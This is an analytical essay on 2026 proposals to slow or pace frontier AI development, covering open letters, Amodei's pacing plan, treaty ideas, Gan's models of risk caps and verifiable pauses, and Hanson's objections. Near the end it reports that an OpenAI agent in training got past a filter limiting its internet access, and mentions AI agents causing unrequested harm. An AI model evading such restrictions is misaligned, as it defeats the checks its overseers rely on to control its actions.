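The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 makes the most modest request. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it argues that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter by the end of the month, and IFP later put the number above 1,300.

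Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project doubts that anyone can prevent superintelligence permanently, but thinks a delay could give the world time to prepare. Its August proposals would let the United States begin alone. All the project's members would aggressively limit the pace of development once AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether doing so would be worthwhile today.

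In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, some politicians call on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. They argue that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though "progress will still seem fast". He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with other states. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies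 is legally difficult without government support, presumably because of competition law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them.

His company would gain or lose from any such rule, which is a reason not to leave the design to him. OpenAI similarly argued in its June blueprint for federal law that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI.

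In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. The proposal closest to a draft treaty is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while still letting people use today's safe applications. The research limits would probably be harder to enforce than the training limits, because people can discuss algorithms without using a data centre.

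Amodei and Miotti disagree mainly about what extra time would achieve. Pacing is enough if a year or two of work can make much more capable models safe, but it only postpones the danger if nobody knows how to control superintelligence by then.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and a short delay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines how much the productivity of safety research matters. In his model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and to ensure that no advance arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

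Most of his numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan adds these assumptions:

- The total computing power available doubles every six months, whatever the regulator does.
- A company divides it among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable.
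- Danger comes both from running the current model and from training a stronger one.
- What researchers learn about safety reduces the danger from every later model.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the danger that far takes nearly six halvings. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the example. If *a* is the true productivity as a fraction of that value, then

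minimum time needed = 17.2 months ÷ *a*

The regulator has 30 months (the original 18 plus the 12-month delay), so it can keep both promises only if *a* is at least 0.57. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted value, the minimum is 34 months, so no rule can work.

Gan also finds a policy that works when *a* is at least 0.69. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. When *a* is exactly 0.69, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

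Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator can't tell whether that productivity is above or below 0.57. The regulator again faces the Collingridge dilemma, because it has to choose a rule before it knows the rule's full effects. A rule that fixes how companies use computing power keeps the delay predictable but leaves the risk unknown, while a risk cap limits the risk but makes the delay unpredictable.

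A pause can also come too late. On the full-speed path with the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of delay starts to raise the total risk after about month 16, because the model already in use is dangerous by then and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Bostrom's 2026 work on timing, which Gan cites, includes a model in which a later pause can be more valuable because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Gan finds that this matters in his scenario only if early safety knowledge also loses much of its value as models advance. In that case, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to about month 9, which lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

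These percentages are not forecasts. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. He cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates are only 5% to 10%. His minimum productivity does not depend on the 75% figure, because he scales the cap along with the risk, but it would change if safety research worked differently than he assumes.

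### Could one country slow down alone?

A separate article in Mint reports that critics doubt a pause could last, because the United States and China are each desperate not to fall behind the other. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States can slow down temporarily without losing its lead. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China drew close. American companies are also vulnerable to theft by foreign governments, so racing ahead might just give China a stronger model to steal.

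A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), tests this in a scenario with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for a year but continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Dividing computing power much as the AI Futures Project suggests, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety research, gives a 41% chance.

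A monthly risk cap does much worse than no rule, raising the chance of catastrophe to 97%. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets an unrestricted follower catch up with an equally capable model. The AI Futures Project favours risk caps partly because they delay the late stages, when capable AI could help most with safety. Its argument is much stronger if the follower also slows down.

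These results depend on assuming that both countries are out of danger as soon as either finishes. If both countries pause for two years, Gan calculates a 7% chance of catastrophe under that assumption, but 79% if each country's development stays dangerous until that country finishes. The model is therefore a better reason to worry about a badly designed national rule than to trust any particular estimate of the benefit.

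### An agreement with a clock

Gan is mainly concerned with how long two rivals could maintain a joint pause. His test case is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training happens only at audited sites.

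Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, though their models don't improve. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, so the other country has less time to discover it and respond.

Each country compares cooperation with cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than an open race, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 units more. Monitoring deters cheating if the rate at which it would detect a secret project, in detections per month, is at least

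ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ months needed to catch up = 0.383 ÷ months needed to catch up

Monitoring also costs money. At Gan's assumed price, monitoring at a rate above 0.0556 would cost each country more than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Detection rate needed | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
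| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, far short of Plan A's five years, even though neither country has cheated. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research extends it to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

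Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating himself, so the dates are only examples. He also assumes that overtaking the other side's paused model is decisive, but in the same scenario the leader can resume on schedule and still finish first, in which case the follower may have little reason to cheat. Deterrence does not require much detection in his model, though few governments would be reassured by the minimum rate, at which monitors would discover a secret project in time in only 32% of cases.

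The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If countries kept adding chips, the time available to respond could halve while inspectors who watched only the models saw no change. An agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would remove this cause, though it would cost far more. It would also help with what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", the unused computing power that could make progress extremely fast once a pause ended.

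### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson doubts that a regime like this could stay small. Its supporters think a treaty between two countries would be enough because the few identifiable companies are based there. But if AI costs keep falling about tenfold a year, as Hanson estimates, regulators would have to cover ever more developers. They could begin with specialised chips and large data centres, but would later have to monitor ordinary hardware too.

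He sees no natural limit to this expansion. Today's most advanced AI has a recognisable structure, but other structures may work as well, and a definition broad enough to include them could cover most software. Agencies also tend to widen their own powers. An AI regulator could therefore end up supervising most of the world's computing.

Regulators could limit only the most powerful systems at any given time and relax the rules for weaker ones. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger AI could keep weaker AI in check. But if the rules slowed the leaders a lot, more and more developers would catch up and become subject to them. Even rules about who may build the most powerful AI, and how, would soon have to bind many countries. Governments have mostly given global regulators only the power to scold and nudge, so Hanson concludes that an effective regime would amount to a world government.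 It would carry the same dangers as Bostrom's singleton.

He also calls "pause" misleading, because he sees no sign of a breakthrough in controlling AI that would let governments end a pause. Regulation also works best against concrete harms in stable industries, but he thinks AI regulation would address vague fears about a fast-changing technology. He accepts that a bad enough problem could justify even an unreliable and damaging remedy, so his conclusion depends on how serious the danger is.

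Some of this has become less convincing. The attack on Hugging Face gave regulators an example of AI agents causing harm that nobody had asked for. Even without a breakthrough, a slowdown could help by giving companies time to apply precautions they already know about. Countries have also made demanding agreements without a world government. For example, nearly all countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Unlike AI, though, those chemicals did not become ten times cheaper to produce every year.

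Hanson's best point is about cost, but it is much more damaging to a permanent prohibition than to limits lasting the year or two that Amodei wants. If building costs also fell tenfold a year, a $1 billion system would cost $10 million after two years, which relatively few organisations could secretly spend on AI. After Plan A's five-year pause, it would cost $10,000. If costs fell only threefold a year, the low end of Hanson's range, it would cost about $4 million after five years. A pause on frontier research would probably slow the fall, but the AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

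### What governments and companies have done

According to Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China behind. Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, which gave Beijing some reason for that view. Such restrictions could make an agreement easier to enforce, since a weaker follower takes longer to catch up. But in Gan's model, a follower that expects to lose the race also has less to gain from cooperating. When the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 55%, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

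On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement did not limit AI development in either country. IFP had recommended in August that Washington use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Amodei himself expects it to be difficult to verify whether authoritarian states comply, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

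Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which each company has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could make companies more careful, but they don't limit the pace of development, and the accord has no legal force.

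Companies have shown they can stop some of their own work quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned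 October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The September pause is the best evidence that stopping is feasible, because OpenAI acted within days and gave up something commercially valuable. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and was responding to faults in its own systems rather than trying to slow frontier AI development as a whole. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its August hold ended, and METR found that Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice their earlier pace in October.

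Government restrictions in 2026 had a similar limitation. Besides the Fable 5 order, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune. Keeping a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it to build the next one. To slow frontier development, a government would have to limit what companies do internally. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept, could check compliance, but someone with authority over all the companies would have to set the limit.
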